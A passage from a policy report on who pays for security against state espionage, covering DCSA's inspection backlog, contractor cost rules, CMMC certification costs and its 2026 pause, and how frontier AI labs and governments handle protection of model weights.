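But DCSA has not been inspecting most facilities as often as it should. In fiscal 2023, 9,611 facilities were due for a review and DCSA completed 3,618. It told its superiors that year that it had the resources to oversee only 25 to 30 percent of cleared industry as required. Officials said that for every year a review was late, they found 1.5 to 2.5 times more weaknesses. So the number of known weaknesses is low partly because DCSA does few inspections.

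DCSA asked for more staff. Its preferred option would have added 436 field staff over several years, including 230 inspectors and 164 computer security specialists. The Pentagon office that supervises the agency adopted none of the options because it thought the request lacked supporting data and a clear link to policy requirements. That criticism may have been fair, but the office did not formally accept the risk of fewer inspections.

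The situation has improved since then. DCSA completed 4,634 reviews in fiscal 2025, and its spending on industrial security rose from $102.8 million in 2023 to $163.2 million. Some of that money went to new software. Many of the extra staff went to headquarters, and the field workforce was only 3 percent larger than in 2021. If about 9,600 facilities were still due for review, inspectors reached roughly half of them.

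DCSA has tried to save inspectors' time by moving about 5,000 lower-risk facilities, which hold no classified material on site, to a central office. In June 2025 that office had 11 government employees and 47 contract staff. Participants in all 12 discussion groups that GAO held with DCSA's field staff criticized the office, often for having too few people. DCSA planned to have the office oversee 800 to 1,200 remote reviews in fiscal 2026, up from 100 the year before, with eight extra staff on loan from the regions.

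Pentagon officials were also considering whether to inspect less often or give more of the work to the Army, Navy and Air Force. Less frequent inspections would reduce the official backlog, but not the number of weaknesses that inspectors had missed.

The way the government pays for inspection helps explain the shortage. DCSA relies on money from Congress instead of inspection fees, and its industrial security work competes with other priorities. The agency spent $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion a year on vetting people, about ten times what it usually spent on overseeing companies. Officials said they had little freedom to move money between the two.

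Even a full set of inspections would not show whether the defenses could stop a state attacker. Inspectors check whether a contractor has followed the manual; they do not stage mock attacks as the NRC does. The number of missing training certificates does not show how many foreign operations failed or how many succeeded undetected. GAO's figures are therefore good evidence that the government is paying for security it does not regularly check, but weak evidence about how much classified information the spending has protected.

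### Reimbursement and thrift

A company that gets its security costs back has less reason to keep them down. In the example, each extra dollar in the security pool initially costs the contractor 50 cents, because the cost-reimbursement contracts cover half. Once the contractor has raised its fixed prices, its share falls to 20 cents, or less if commercial customers also pay more. A contractor with only cost-reimbursement work would get the whole dollar back.

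Federal law limits the incentive to overspend by prohibiting contracts that set the fee as a percentage of what the contractor spends. A contractor with a fixed fee does not earn more on its current contract by hiring an unnecessary guard, but it may earn more on the next one, since the government usually considers expected costs when it negotiates the fee.

Some waste may be acceptable if it buys stronger security, since a contractor left to itself would spend no more than it stood to lose. If the government pays half the cost, the contractor will buy protection that is worth only half its cost to the contractor. The subsidy can correct for underspending, but, as with the chemical plant's subsidized fence, the contractor may pass over better measures whose full cost it would bear, such as dropping a profitable foreign partnership.

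#### The move to fixed prices

The Trump administration wants to reduce reimbursement. In the White House's *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), an executive order of April 30, the president complained that federal purchasing had tolerated "bloated overhead" and weak incentives. The order makes fixed-price contracts the default as far as the law allows, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Executive Order Directs Agencies to Default to Fixed-Price (and Performance-Based) Contracting* (2026).

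Suppose the government converted the example's $200 million of cost-reimbursement work to fixed prices based on the original 3 percent rate. If the contractor then raised its security spending from $12 million to $16 million on its own initiative, it would bear the whole $4 million, instead of $2 million, until it could raise its prices. It would also keep all the savings if it cut security spending by $4 million.

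A contractor on a fixed-price contract keeps what it saves on security, so it has a strong reason to cut guards, including ones it needs. Competition adds to the pressure, because a bidder that plans for less security can offer a lower price. A government that relies on fixed prices therefore needs good inspections to stop contractors from cutting necessary protection, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) has struggled to carry out the inspections already on its schedule.

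#### What auditors can and cannot catch

Audits are the main safeguard against waste in cost-reimbursement contracts. After each year, the contractor submits its actual overhead costs, and one of its senior officials certifies that they include nothing the rules forbid. The Defense Contract Audit Agency, a separate Pentagon agency, can examine the records and question costs. A contractor that includes a cost the rules expressly prohibit may have to pay a penalty as well as lose the reimbursement.

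Under these rules, auditors can catch improper charges more easily than excessive ones. An auditor can easily reject alcohol billed as a security expense. Deciding whether a site needs 30 guards or 20 is much harder, and the auditor has little reason to question the charge, since the rules expressly allow guards' wages. If the government decides that the cost of ten guards was unreasonable, it can refuse to pay it, but the penalty for claiming expressly prohibited costs would normally not apply.

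Auditors do not look for missing security. If a contractor hires ten fewer guards than it should, its costs are lower and the auditor has nothing to question. Only DCSA's inspectors, who check contractors against the manual, are likely to notice the shortfall.

A contractor and the government can agree in advance how to treat an unusual expense. This would help a company about to build an expensive secure facility, since it could learn before spending the money whether the government considered the cost reasonable. The government could also suggest a cheaper design.

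Larger contractors must follow the Cost Accounting Standards, which require them to measure and allocate costs consistently. This makes it harder to shift security costs from commercial customers to the government. The Cost Accounting Standards Board's *Increase of Monetary Thresholds and Other Matters Related to Cost Accounting Standards* (March 2026) proposed raising the contract values at which the standards apply, which would exempt more contracts.

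Congress has gone further for "nontraditional" defense contractors, companies that do little traditional defense work. A recent law exempts them from the federal cost rules and from having to give the government certified cost data, according to PubKGroup's *A Sweeping NDAA Change Could Strip Away Decades of Cost Rules*. The change could affect more than 90 percent of defense companies, measured by number of companies rather than dollars.

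An exempt company with classified work would still have to follow the operating manual. It would spend less on accountants, and the government would find it harder to see how much of the contract price went to security.

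## Cybersecurity requirements for contractors who handle unclassified defense data

The operating manual for cleared contractors covers only classified information, but a foreign government can learn a lot about American weapons from unclassified material. A contractor may keep drawings of a missile part or the results of a sonar test on the same office network as its payroll. The government calls the sensitive part of this material controlled unclassified information, or CUI. CUI is information that the government creates or owns, or that a company holds for it, and that a law or policy requires or allows agencies to protect.

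In June 2018 the Washington Post reported that, in January and February, hackers working for the Chinese government had broken into the computers of a contractor for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Rhode Island. They took 614 gigabytes of data, including plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile for submarines, material on a secretive project called Sea Dragon, and part of the Navy's library on submarine electronic warfare. The data was on an unclassified network, though officials told the newspaper that the files might count as classified when combined.

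After the theft, the Navy had to assume that China knew about a weapon not yet deployed at sea. The defense secretary asked the Pentagon's inspector general to look into contractors' security, and the Navy ordered stricter network security terms in contracts for its most important programs. The government did not name the contractor, so outsiders can't tell how much the theft cost the company.

American intelligence agencies reported in 2025 that foreign states were still targeting defense companies for sensitive information, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). The Pentagon relies on about 200,000 companies, roughly three-quarters of them small.

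### The clause, the controls and the certificate

Contractors must protect unclassified defense data under DFARS 252.204-7012, a contract clause in the Pentagon's supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The clause gave them until the end of 2017 to implement a set of security controls on any network that holds covered defense information. They must also report cyber incidents within 72 hours and include the clause in subcontracts with companies that handle the data.

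The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, set out the security requirements in NIST SP 800-171. The version the Pentagon enforces has 110 requirements, including two-step logins, limits on which employees can open which files, prompt software updates and records of network activity.

None of the 110 requirements is specifically a defense against foreign governments. NIST wrote a second publication for that, SP 800-172, with 35 enhanced requirements aimed at what it calls advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled attackers who keep trying for months or years. Most contractors do not have to meet any of the 35.

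For years the government mostly took contractors' word that they had the controls. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, was supposed to change that. Congress called for a common framework in 2019, and the Pentagon set up the first version in 2020. After companies complained about its complexity, it cut the number of levels from five to three. The main rule is the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), and a second rule from the Department of Defense (2025) put the program into contracts.

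| Level | Data | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2, self-assessed | Some CUI | 110 | The company, every three years |
| 2, certified | Most defense-related CUI | 110 | An outside firm the company hires, every three years |
| 3 | CUI for critical programs | 110, plus 24 of the enhanced ones | Pentagon assessors, every three years |

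A company can pass CMMC Level 2 without implementing every control, but it must score at least 80 percent, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). A company that passes with gaps gets conditional status and has 180 days to close them.

The Pentagon planned a four-phase rollout. Self-assessments began on November 10, 2025. Outside certification for Level 2 was due to start a year later, followed by Level 3 reviews in November 2027 and full coverage in November 2028. On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the second phase and all later milestones, as the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced. (This is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) The self-assessment requirement and the underlying clause remain in force.

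According to Byte Back (2026), a companion memo told contracting officers to remove the outside certification and Level 3 requirements from new solicitations, and from existing contracts at the next option period or administrative change.

### What the Pentagon counts as a new cost

The Pentagon's cost estimates include the cost of preparing for an assessment, going through it and affirming the result each year, but not the cost of putting the controls in place. The clause had already required the Level 2 controls by the end of 2017, and another regulation had required the Level 1 controls even earlier, so the costs of both "should already have been incurred", according to the proposed rule quoted by DefenseScoop.

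At Level 3, it also counted the cost of the controls themselves, because no earlier rule had required them. The 2024 rule's approximate estimates per company are below.

| Level | Small company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,000 a year | $4,000 a year |
| 2, self-assessed | $37,000 every three years | $49,000 every three years |
| 2, certified | $105,000 every three years | $118,000 every three years |
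| 3, new controls only | $2.7 million to install, then $490,000 a year | $21.1 million to install, then $4.1 million a year |

Small companies pay more at Level 1 because the Pentagon assumed they would hire outside help.

The increase in cost at Level 3 is the closest figure in these rules to a price for defense against state attackers. Installing the 24 extra controls would cost a small company about 26 times as much as a three-year Level 2 certification. The Pentagon expected only about 1,500 companies to need Level 3.

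A small company's first assessment and affirmation for Level 2 certification cost about $102,000, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. About $31,000 of that goes to the assessor, and the rest is mainly the company's own time and paperwork. A company that still lacks the required controls has to pay for those too, which the US Small Business Administration estimates can bring the total to about $594,000.

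If both estimates are right, about $490,000 of the $594,000 worst case has little to do with assessment. Much of it would pay for protection that companies handling CUI have been required to have since 2017. People often confuse the cost of protection with the cost of assessment. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), for example, describes the whole $594,000 as the possible cost of third-party certification.

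The Pentagon's accounting is fair to a company that signed the clause in 2017 and ignored it, but it is less useful for a company deciding in 2026 whether to enter defense work. That company has to pay for both the controls and the assessment, whichever rule required them first.

#### Whether companies can charge it to the government

Pentagon officials have said for years that contractors can pass security costs on to the government. In 2019 Katie Arrington, then leading the CMMC program, told contractors that security was an allowable cost. In Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025), another official, Stacy Bostjanick, said contractors were "going to pass it on to the government". Her office was helping program managers budget for higher prices.

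CSIS reports that during the rulemaking, commenters asked the Pentagon to state in the rule that the costs of reassessment and recertification would be reimbursable, and the Pentagon declined. The ordinary cost rules therefore apply. They let a contractor include reasonable security expenses in its overhead pool but do not guarantee that the contractor will recover the money.

### Allowable but not recovered

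Suppose a machine shop has annual sales of $5 million and spends $150,000 a year on its protected network and certification. It divides that cost among its customers in proportion to how much each one buys.

| Customer | Yearly sales | Share of the cost | What may stop the shop recovering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon, at fixed prices agreed in 2024 | $1 million | $30,000 | The price is already set |
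| A large defense contractor | $2 million | $60,000 | The buyer can choose a cheaper supplier |
| Commercial customers | $2 million | $60,000 | They don't need the protection |

Even if an auditor accepted the full cost as reasonable, the shop could still recover none of it. At an 8 percent profit margin, the shop earns $400,000 a year, so the unrecovered cost would take more than a third of its profit.

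The fixed-price contract can be a particular problem if it has option years, which let the government extend the work at prices agreed at the start. GAO notes that the Pentagon may make certification a condition of using an option on a contract signed before the program began. The shop would have to pay for certification while still working at the old prices, or give up the extension. The clause that allows a price adjustment when the government changes its security requirements covers only classified contracts. The shop might get a higher price under its contract's general terms on changes, but it would have to negotiate for it.

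The shop makes the second row of sales as a subcontractor, so it has no contract with the government for them and cannot bill the Pentagon. It has to persuade the larger contractor to pay more. If the larger contractor agrees and has a cost-reimbursement contract, the government ends up paying. If the larger contractor has a fixed-price contract, it has good reason to refuse.

Large contractors also decide how many small ones face the cost. According to CSIS, they have increasingly demanded Level 2 from subcontractors whose work does not involve CUI, in case it later does. The subcontractor pays for this precaution, so it costs the large contractor little. Government offices can also shift costs to contractors by marking too much information as CUI, since the office that marks a file doesn't pay to protect it.

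The commercial customers in the third row will not pay extra for a network built to Pentagon standards if a rival shop without one makes the same part. If the shop moved its defense files to a separate network and charged the cost of that network only to defense work, it would have to recover the cost from $3 million of sales instead of $5 million.

A larger company can also spread the expense over more sales. The shop's $150,000 is 3 percent of its sales, but a company with $500 million of sales could spend $2.5 million on the same job and add only half a percent to its prices.

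#### Paying before the first contract

Under the suspended phase, many companies would have needed a certificate before they could compete for a contract. A newcomer that had to spend the full $594,000 to qualify for one contract, and would earn 10 percent on it, would need the contract to be worth $5.9 million to break even. This assumes that it is sure to win and that competition keeps it from raising its price. With a one-in-four chance of winning, the contract would have to be worth about $24 million.

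A company that wins a contract can recover some of its early spending through later prices, but one that loses every bid recovers none of it. CSIS points out that this favors existing contractors, whose networks already comply and whose current contracts help pay for them. The Pentagon says it wants more newcomers, but treating this spending as an allowable cost helps them much less than a grant would.

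### How well the requirements have worked

Self-reporting worked badly. The inspector general found in 2019 that contractors had not consistently put the controls in place. A 2022 review found that all ten research contractors it examined had broken the standards. Ten is a small sample, but the result casts doubt on the Pentagon's assumption that companies had already paid for their controls.

Outside certification has had little time to take effect. The Cyber AB, the nonprofit that accredits the assessment firms, reported in August 2026 that about 2,000 contractors had earned Level 2 certificates since early 2025. The Defense Department estimated in its 2024 rule that about 76,600 companies would need one, so fewer than 3 percent had been certified.

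There was a shortage of assessors. Late 2025 figures showed 92 approved assessment firms and 633 certified assessors. By August 2026 there were more than 110 firms and 1,100 assessors, according to The Cyber AB (2026). To assess 76,600 companies every three years, each of those 110 firms would have to finish about 230 assessments a year, or nearly one every working day. GAO warned in March that the Pentagon had not worked out what to do if there were too few assessors. Officials said they could issue waivers, but GAO thought frequent waivers would defeat the purpose of the program.

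Like an inspection of a classified facility, a certificate shows that a company followed the rules, not that its controls keep spies out.

#### Companies leaving defense work

When the Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC, it claimed that recent data, including Small Business Administration reports, confirmed that the program was forcing innovative companies out of the industry. Its announcement did not give the number of companies.

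The claim is plausible because some large contractors and Pentagon offices had begun to demand certificates early, but most companies had not yet faced a government requirement for outside certification. By GAO's earlier count, the number of small businesses with defense contracts fell by about 43 percent between 2011 and 2020. That was before CMMC appeared in ordinary contracts, so CMMC may have added to the decline but could not have started it.

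#### Penalties for false reports

The False Claims Act lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly charges it under false pretenses. Whistleblowers can bring cases themselves and keep part of the money. *Update on the CMMC Pause*, by the security vendor Hive Systems, cites two recent settlements: $4.6 million from MORSE Corp and $875,000 from Georgia Tech Research Corporation. The vendor stresses that a company can be liable for a false certification even if nobody breaches its network.

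MORSE, a Massachusetts contractor, gave itself a score of 104 out of 110 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was minus 142. The scoring method subtracts points for each missing control, so a score can fall well below zero. MORSE did not correct its score with the Pentagon until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena.

A penalty of that size deters a company only if the company thinks it is likely enough to be caught. If a company can save $490,000 by leaving its network as it is and would pay $4.6 million if the government found out, lying saves it money on average as long as the chance of getting caught is below about 11 percent. This leaves aside lost contracts and the cost of fixing the network later. Few outsiders see a small firm's network, so the government depends heavily on whistleblowers.

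The suspension may make these cases more common. Ramish and Prince (2026), two lawyers who advise contractors, argue in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that it could increase companies' legal exposure. Without an outside assessor to find mistakes first, an inflated score can remain in government records for longer.

### Small firms' complaints and the Pentagon's reply

Small manufacturers object mainly to paying a fixed cost that has little to do with their size or risk. The Foundry Industry Coalition's *Foundry Industry Comments on Reforming CMMC* (2026) describes companies that cast metal parts for ships, aircraft and weapons and often have no cybersecurity staff. A company like this that handles a few drawings may have to meet the same requirements as a much larger one that handles thousands.

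During the rulemaking, the Pentagon answered that these companies had already agreed to the controls and that it was only asking them to prove they were complying. By July 2026, its leaders had largely taken the companies' side. Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, cited "paralyzing costs". The head of the Small Business Administration said the program affected more than 100,000 small businesses, according to GovConWire.

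The Pentagon asked companies for their views and set up a task force to review CMMC. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that the Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said that over half favored the pause. She agreed that CMMC had hit small and medium-sized businesses "inappropriately hard", and complained that it checked security at a single point in time and ignored the machines on factory floors.

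The responses look less favorable to the Pentagon's case when sorted by type of cost. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* relays a news investigation of internal Pentagon summaries, which covered 997 responses, 509 of them from the defense industry. Many companies complained about software licenses, specialized systems, paperwork and confusion over which information needed protection. Some also complained about the price of outside assessments. Suspending certification removes the need to pay for assessments, but companies still have to buy the licenses and systems because the clause still requires the controls.

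The Cyber AB wants certification restored. It argues that about 80 percent of the assessment firms are small businesses that met the same 110 requirements without being able to charge the cost to a defense contract. That argument deserves some caution, because the organization depends on the program and security firms should find the work easier than a foundry does. Its account of its own experience is more persuasive, since it admits that its self-assessment was less rigorous than the outside reviews that followed. Its staff had an incentive to underreport gaps, because any gap they reported to their managers could look like their own failure.

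An outside assessor also has a conflict of interest, because the company it assesses chooses and pays it. The Pentagon could avoid both problems by doing the assessments itself, at taxpayers' expense. The Cyber AB thinks the Pentagon could not assess so many companies, and the inspection backlog for classified facilities supports that view.

In October the task force outlined short- and medium-term steps, as Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported. According to Hive Systems, the steps included clearer marking of CUI, more consistent guidance for assessors and credit for work done under other security standards. The task force also discussed restarting the second phase in a narrower form. None of these changes had been approved by the end of October, and the Pentagon had not set a new date for outside certification.

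CSIS suggests ten-year government loans for the initial costs, which companies could repay through their contract rates. A loan would help a newcomer get through the months before its first contract. But interest is not an allowable cost, so companies could not recover it through those rates. A company that borrowed $594,000 at 5 percent would pay about $175,000 in interest over ten years. It would need an exception to the rule or a cheaper loan. Grants avoid the interest, and Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already have programs that cover CMMC expenses.

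### Free services from the NSA and the Cyber Crime Center

The Pentagon also gives contractors in-kind help. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects military networks, offers free services through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. One blocks a company's computers from connecting to internet addresses known to be malicious, using a list that draws on NSA intelligence. Another scans the company's internet-facing systems for weaknesses. The NSA also shares information about foreign hacking groups.

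A company qualifies for the help if it has a Pentagon contract or subcontract, or access to non-public Pentagon information, even if it is not a cleared contractor. The machine shop in the example, which has little power to raise its prices, can therefore get the help. By 2024 the center was working with more than 1,000 companies, many of them small, out of 200,000 in the industry.

The Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center runs an older program that grew out of work begun with selected contractors in 2007. It warns members about threats, analyzes malicious software they find and helps them test their defenses. Only cleared contractors could join until April 2024, when the Pentagon opened the program to other companies that handle covered defense information on their own networks. About 1,000 companies had joined by then, and the change made tens of thousands eligible. For companies that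 need more basic help, the Pentagon offers free tools and training through Project Spectrum.

These services cost a company almost nothing to use and include some it could not buy, such as warnings based on spying. They also suit a government that would rather not subsidize each company's spending, because one list of malicious addresses can protect a thousand networks for little more than the cost of protecting one. But the services meet only a few of the 110 requirements. A company that uses every service must still buy its own secure systems, train its staff and keep its records in order.

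Low enrollment limits what the services can do. A small company may not know about them, may have nobody to act on a warning, or may hesitate to involve an intelligence agency in its network security. Joining is voluntary, so the companies with the weakest security may well be the ones that don't join.

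## What frontier AI labs and governments pay for now

American AI labs have no equivalent for their model weights of the design basis threat that reactor owners must defend against or the operating manual that cleared contractors must follow. Each lab decides which attackers to defend against and pays for the defense from revenue or investors' money. The federal government gives labs some intelligence and testing, but no known program reimburses them for keeping foreign spies out.

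### What Security Level 5 would require

RAND's Level 4 describes a system that can probably stop the ordinary operations of leading cyber powers. Level 5 concerns those governments' highest-priority operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is the first draft of a standard for Level 5.

The NRC keeps the size of its assumed attack secret, but the draft standard's is public. The draft assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public research, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They can also use access that their government has spent decades acquiring. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, so a complete list would be longer. Security officials at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

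A lab at Level 5 would do its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would sit in even more isolated areas called weight enclaves, each inside a single facility. Researchers would have to test and cryptographically sign each program before running it in an enclave.

A physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave would protect the weights even if other defenses failed. The draft doesn't specify the exact limit, but at 1 megabit per second, copying 2 terabytes of weights would take about six months. The limit would also hinder labs that train one model at several sites, because they have to move huge amounts of data between them. They would have to carry anything above the limit on encrypted disks, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make such training infeasible.

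The buildings would follow the rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms holding their most sensitive secrets. They would have almost no windows, interlocking doors that stop anyone from following an employee in, and shielding to contain the computers' radio emissions. At least two people with the highest level of vetting would have to be present at all times. If a reactor needs four or five guards to keep one post staffed around the clock, a lab would need eight to ten of these vetted people for each area it runs day and night.

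The draft also calls for features that AI chips do not yet fully have. A chip should be able to hide its memory from its host computer, even if an attacker controls that computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host's processor for part of this protection, and designers of commercial chips generally assume that nobody will attack the hardware physically. Chip makers have to design such features in before production starts, so labs must negotiate for them years ahead. The chip maker would probably pay for the design work at first, then spread the cost over all buyers, including those who don't need the protection.

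The draft sets five levels of vetting for staff. Everyone would fill in a private version of the form that applicants for government clearances use, and people in the top two levels would also sit for interviews. But a private company cannot investigate its employees the way a government can. Thiergart and colleagues suggest labs may need government help, perhaps through classified contracts. A lab with such a contract could have the government pay for its employees' background investigations, as cleared contractors do, though the lab would still need a sponsor.

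Clearances may not suit the labs anyway. In her 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart judged the process too slow for the AI industry and noted that a very high proportion of labs' technical staff are not US citizens. Normally, only US citizens can get a clearance.

The draft's goal is for labs to have the option of Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Money alone may not achieve that, because nobody can yet reliably detect training data that a sophisticated attacker has poisoned, and the draft leaves open whether encrypted links between distant sites could withstand a state attacker.

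### No solid estimate of the cost

Nobody has published a solid estimate of what Level 5 would cost a lab. The largest published figure is in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 proposal for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. In it, Nevo, who led the RAND work on model weights, wrote that full-scale Level 5 data centers would require "tens of billions in funding", but he did not break the figure down.

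That figure covers whole data centers, which labs would need even without a threat of theft. The cost of security is only the difference between the cost of a secure data center and that of an ordinary one with the same computing power. If a secure site cost $30 billion, for example, Nevo's estimate would be consistent with security costing $3 billion (if an ordinary site cost $27 billion) or $10 billion (if it cost $20 billion).

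The Pentagon estimates that a larger company would spend about $21 million to install the protections required by its strictest network security rules for contractors. That figure is more precise, but it doesn't help much in estimating a frontier lab's costs, because those contractors don't have to build shielded data centers or wait for new chips.

Slower research may cost a lab more than the buildings do. Thiergart warned in her talk that limiting each employee's access to information as strictly as secret US programs do would bring "prohibitive productivity costs", but she gave no number. If a lab spent $10 billion a year on research and these limits made that research 10 percent less productive, it would lose $1 billion worth of research a year.

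The payment rules for defense contractors cover this cost poorly. A contractor can charge the government for a guard's wages, but not for losses from a commercial product that comes out late. The government would pay for the extra hours if the lab did the research under a cost-reimbursement contract, but the lab would bear the loss itself for research on its own products.

Anthropic planned to finish a preliminary analysis of the costs and timelines of isolated networks by September 30, 2026, according to its *Previous goals*. In October it announced that it had built prototype environments to test how much isolation would reduce productivity, and had listed the controls it would need. The announcement included no figures for cost or lost productivity.

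### Where the labs stand

Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing Level 2 and moving toward Level 3, with a few perhaps starting on Level 4. She stressed that this was her own assessment. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a policy essay in the newsletter Attack Surface AI, put the leading labs at roughly Level 3, which is not meant to stop state attackers. Neither estimate is based on a published audit.

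The essay also lists security lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. In March, a misconfigured website system revealed early information about Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April, a group of unauthorized users used access Anthropic had given a contractor to reach Mythos Preview, which the company had released only to selected organizations. These lapses suggest weak basic security, but using a model is not the same as copying its weights, and the essay does not blame a foreign state for any of them.

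The essay notes that Anthropic lets only approved programs run on its systems, a Level 4 measure, and limits how fast data can leave its network, though with less robust technology than Level 4 requires.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, last updated in October 2026, sets a target of July 1, 2027, for most of a long list of security improvements. The company also plans to run some of its models in isolated environments soon. But in May it was skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, and it had given little attention in its prototype work to the physical security they would need. Anthropic also thinks its AI could automate the work of top research teams as early as 2027. If it is right about both timelines, it may build the models most worth stealing before it has the isolated networks that could protect them.

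### Which attackers the labs' policies cover

Anthropic has been the most explicit about which attackers its security measures don't cover. In May 2025 it began applying a set of protections called ASL-3 to its most capable models. The security part of ASL-3 required Anthropic to be "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal the models' weights.

The policy also excluded some insiders. Until that month, it explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. According to the policy's version history, Anthropic then widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard therefore did not cover an ordinary engineer whom a foreign intelligence service had bribed or threatened. This is a realistic way to lose secrets, and Thiergart's talk mentions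 a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about the company's chip designs.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The old version set out the protections that each level of AI capability would require and, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, included a commitment to pause if necessary. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) explained that one company alone might be unable to provide some of the strictest protections, citing RAND's judgment that Level 5 security was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

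Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. In its roadmap, the company hopes to stay highly protected against "most attackers" but does not promise a particular level of protection against future ones. The roadmap no longer sets the limit of that protection at attackers who work for a state, and it doesn't commit to stopping the best of them.

Google DeepMind's policy in early 2025 used RAND's security levels. Nevo reports that for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, DeepMind planned only Level 2 security, which would not stop organized criminals or insiders. The policy recommended stronger security for models that could automate AI research, but not Level 5. DeepMind has since revised the policy.

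OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework was less specific. It named no attackers, which makes it harder to hold the company to than a policy that openly excludes some. Nevo found no commitment to concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. *Closing the AI Security Gap* credits OpenAI for requiring extra safeguards while it is developing a model that reaches its "Critical" risk level, even if it never releases the model, but finds the details of those safeguards vague or missing.

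### A company policy compared with a legal exemption

A lab that leaves top state attackers out of its policy saves money, as a reactor owner does under the enemy-of-the-state rule, and nobody else has to provide the missing protection. The reasons are also similar, since regulators excused reactor owners from defending against attacks they thought private companies could not defeat, and Anthropic argues that a company may be unable to reach Level 5 alone.

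Legally, a lab's policy doesn't limit what Congress or a regulator can demand, whereas the enemy-of-the-state rule prevents the NRC from demanding certain protections from a reactor applicant unless it changes the rule. A reactor owner sued after an enemy attack could cite the rule in its defense, but a lab could not excuse itself by citing its own policy. Lawyers for the victims might use the policy as evidence that the lab had foreseen a theft by a foreign state and decided not to guard against it.

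The public has less say over a company policy than over a government regulation. The AEC published its proposed rule, and Paul Siegel challenged it in court, though he lost. Anthropic changed its footnote on insiders without needing anyone's permission. A company can also tighten its policy just as quickly, whereas the enemy-of-the-state rule has lasted almost 60 years.

The Atomic Energy Commission named the agencies it expected to defend reactors, so Congress knew whom to ask. Anthropic's February announcement mentions the national security community as a source of help, but no agency has accepted the job of providing it.

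### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union regulate how frontier labs manage serious risks. None of their laws requires a lab to be able to stop a top state attacker, and none provides funding for lab security.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased model weights from theft or tampering. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework.

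The law leaves the company to decide how strong those protections should be. A lab could be fined for breaking a promise to stop foreign intelligence services, so promising only to stop criminals carries less legal risk. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document for these laws and describes the goals in its roadmap as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". That lets it set higher goals in the roadmap than the compliance document legally binds it to meet.

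Theft also does not always trigger a report. Under SB 53, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident if the theft results in death or injury, and a foreign government that copied a model and used it quietly might cause neither. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that how California carries out the law will affect AI policy elsewhere in the country and abroad.

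New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on published frameworks. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

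The European Union's AI Act comes closest to directly requiring companies to secure weights. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must give the model and its physical infrastructure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection", but the Act does not define "adequate". A voluntary code of practice asks companies to name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any others they expect. A company could reasonably expect foreign spies, but the code does not set Level 5 as the standard.

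European fines can be much larger. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with €20 billion in sales, the maximum would be €600 million. A fine that large might justify substantial security spending, whereas a $1 million fine in California would be tiny next to the cost of a shielded data center.

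The American AI Security Act, introduced in Congress on September 18, 2026, would make some federal requirements mandatory (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). It had not become law by early December.

### What the federal government provides

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) directed the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies to help AI developers protect their work from hackers and insiders. It also called for a center where companies and agencies could share threat information, and for standards for high-security data centers that the military and intelligence agencies would use. Those standards could help labs too, since a data center built for secret government work needs many of the same defenses. The plan could not give the agencies money for these tasks, because only Congress can appropriate it.

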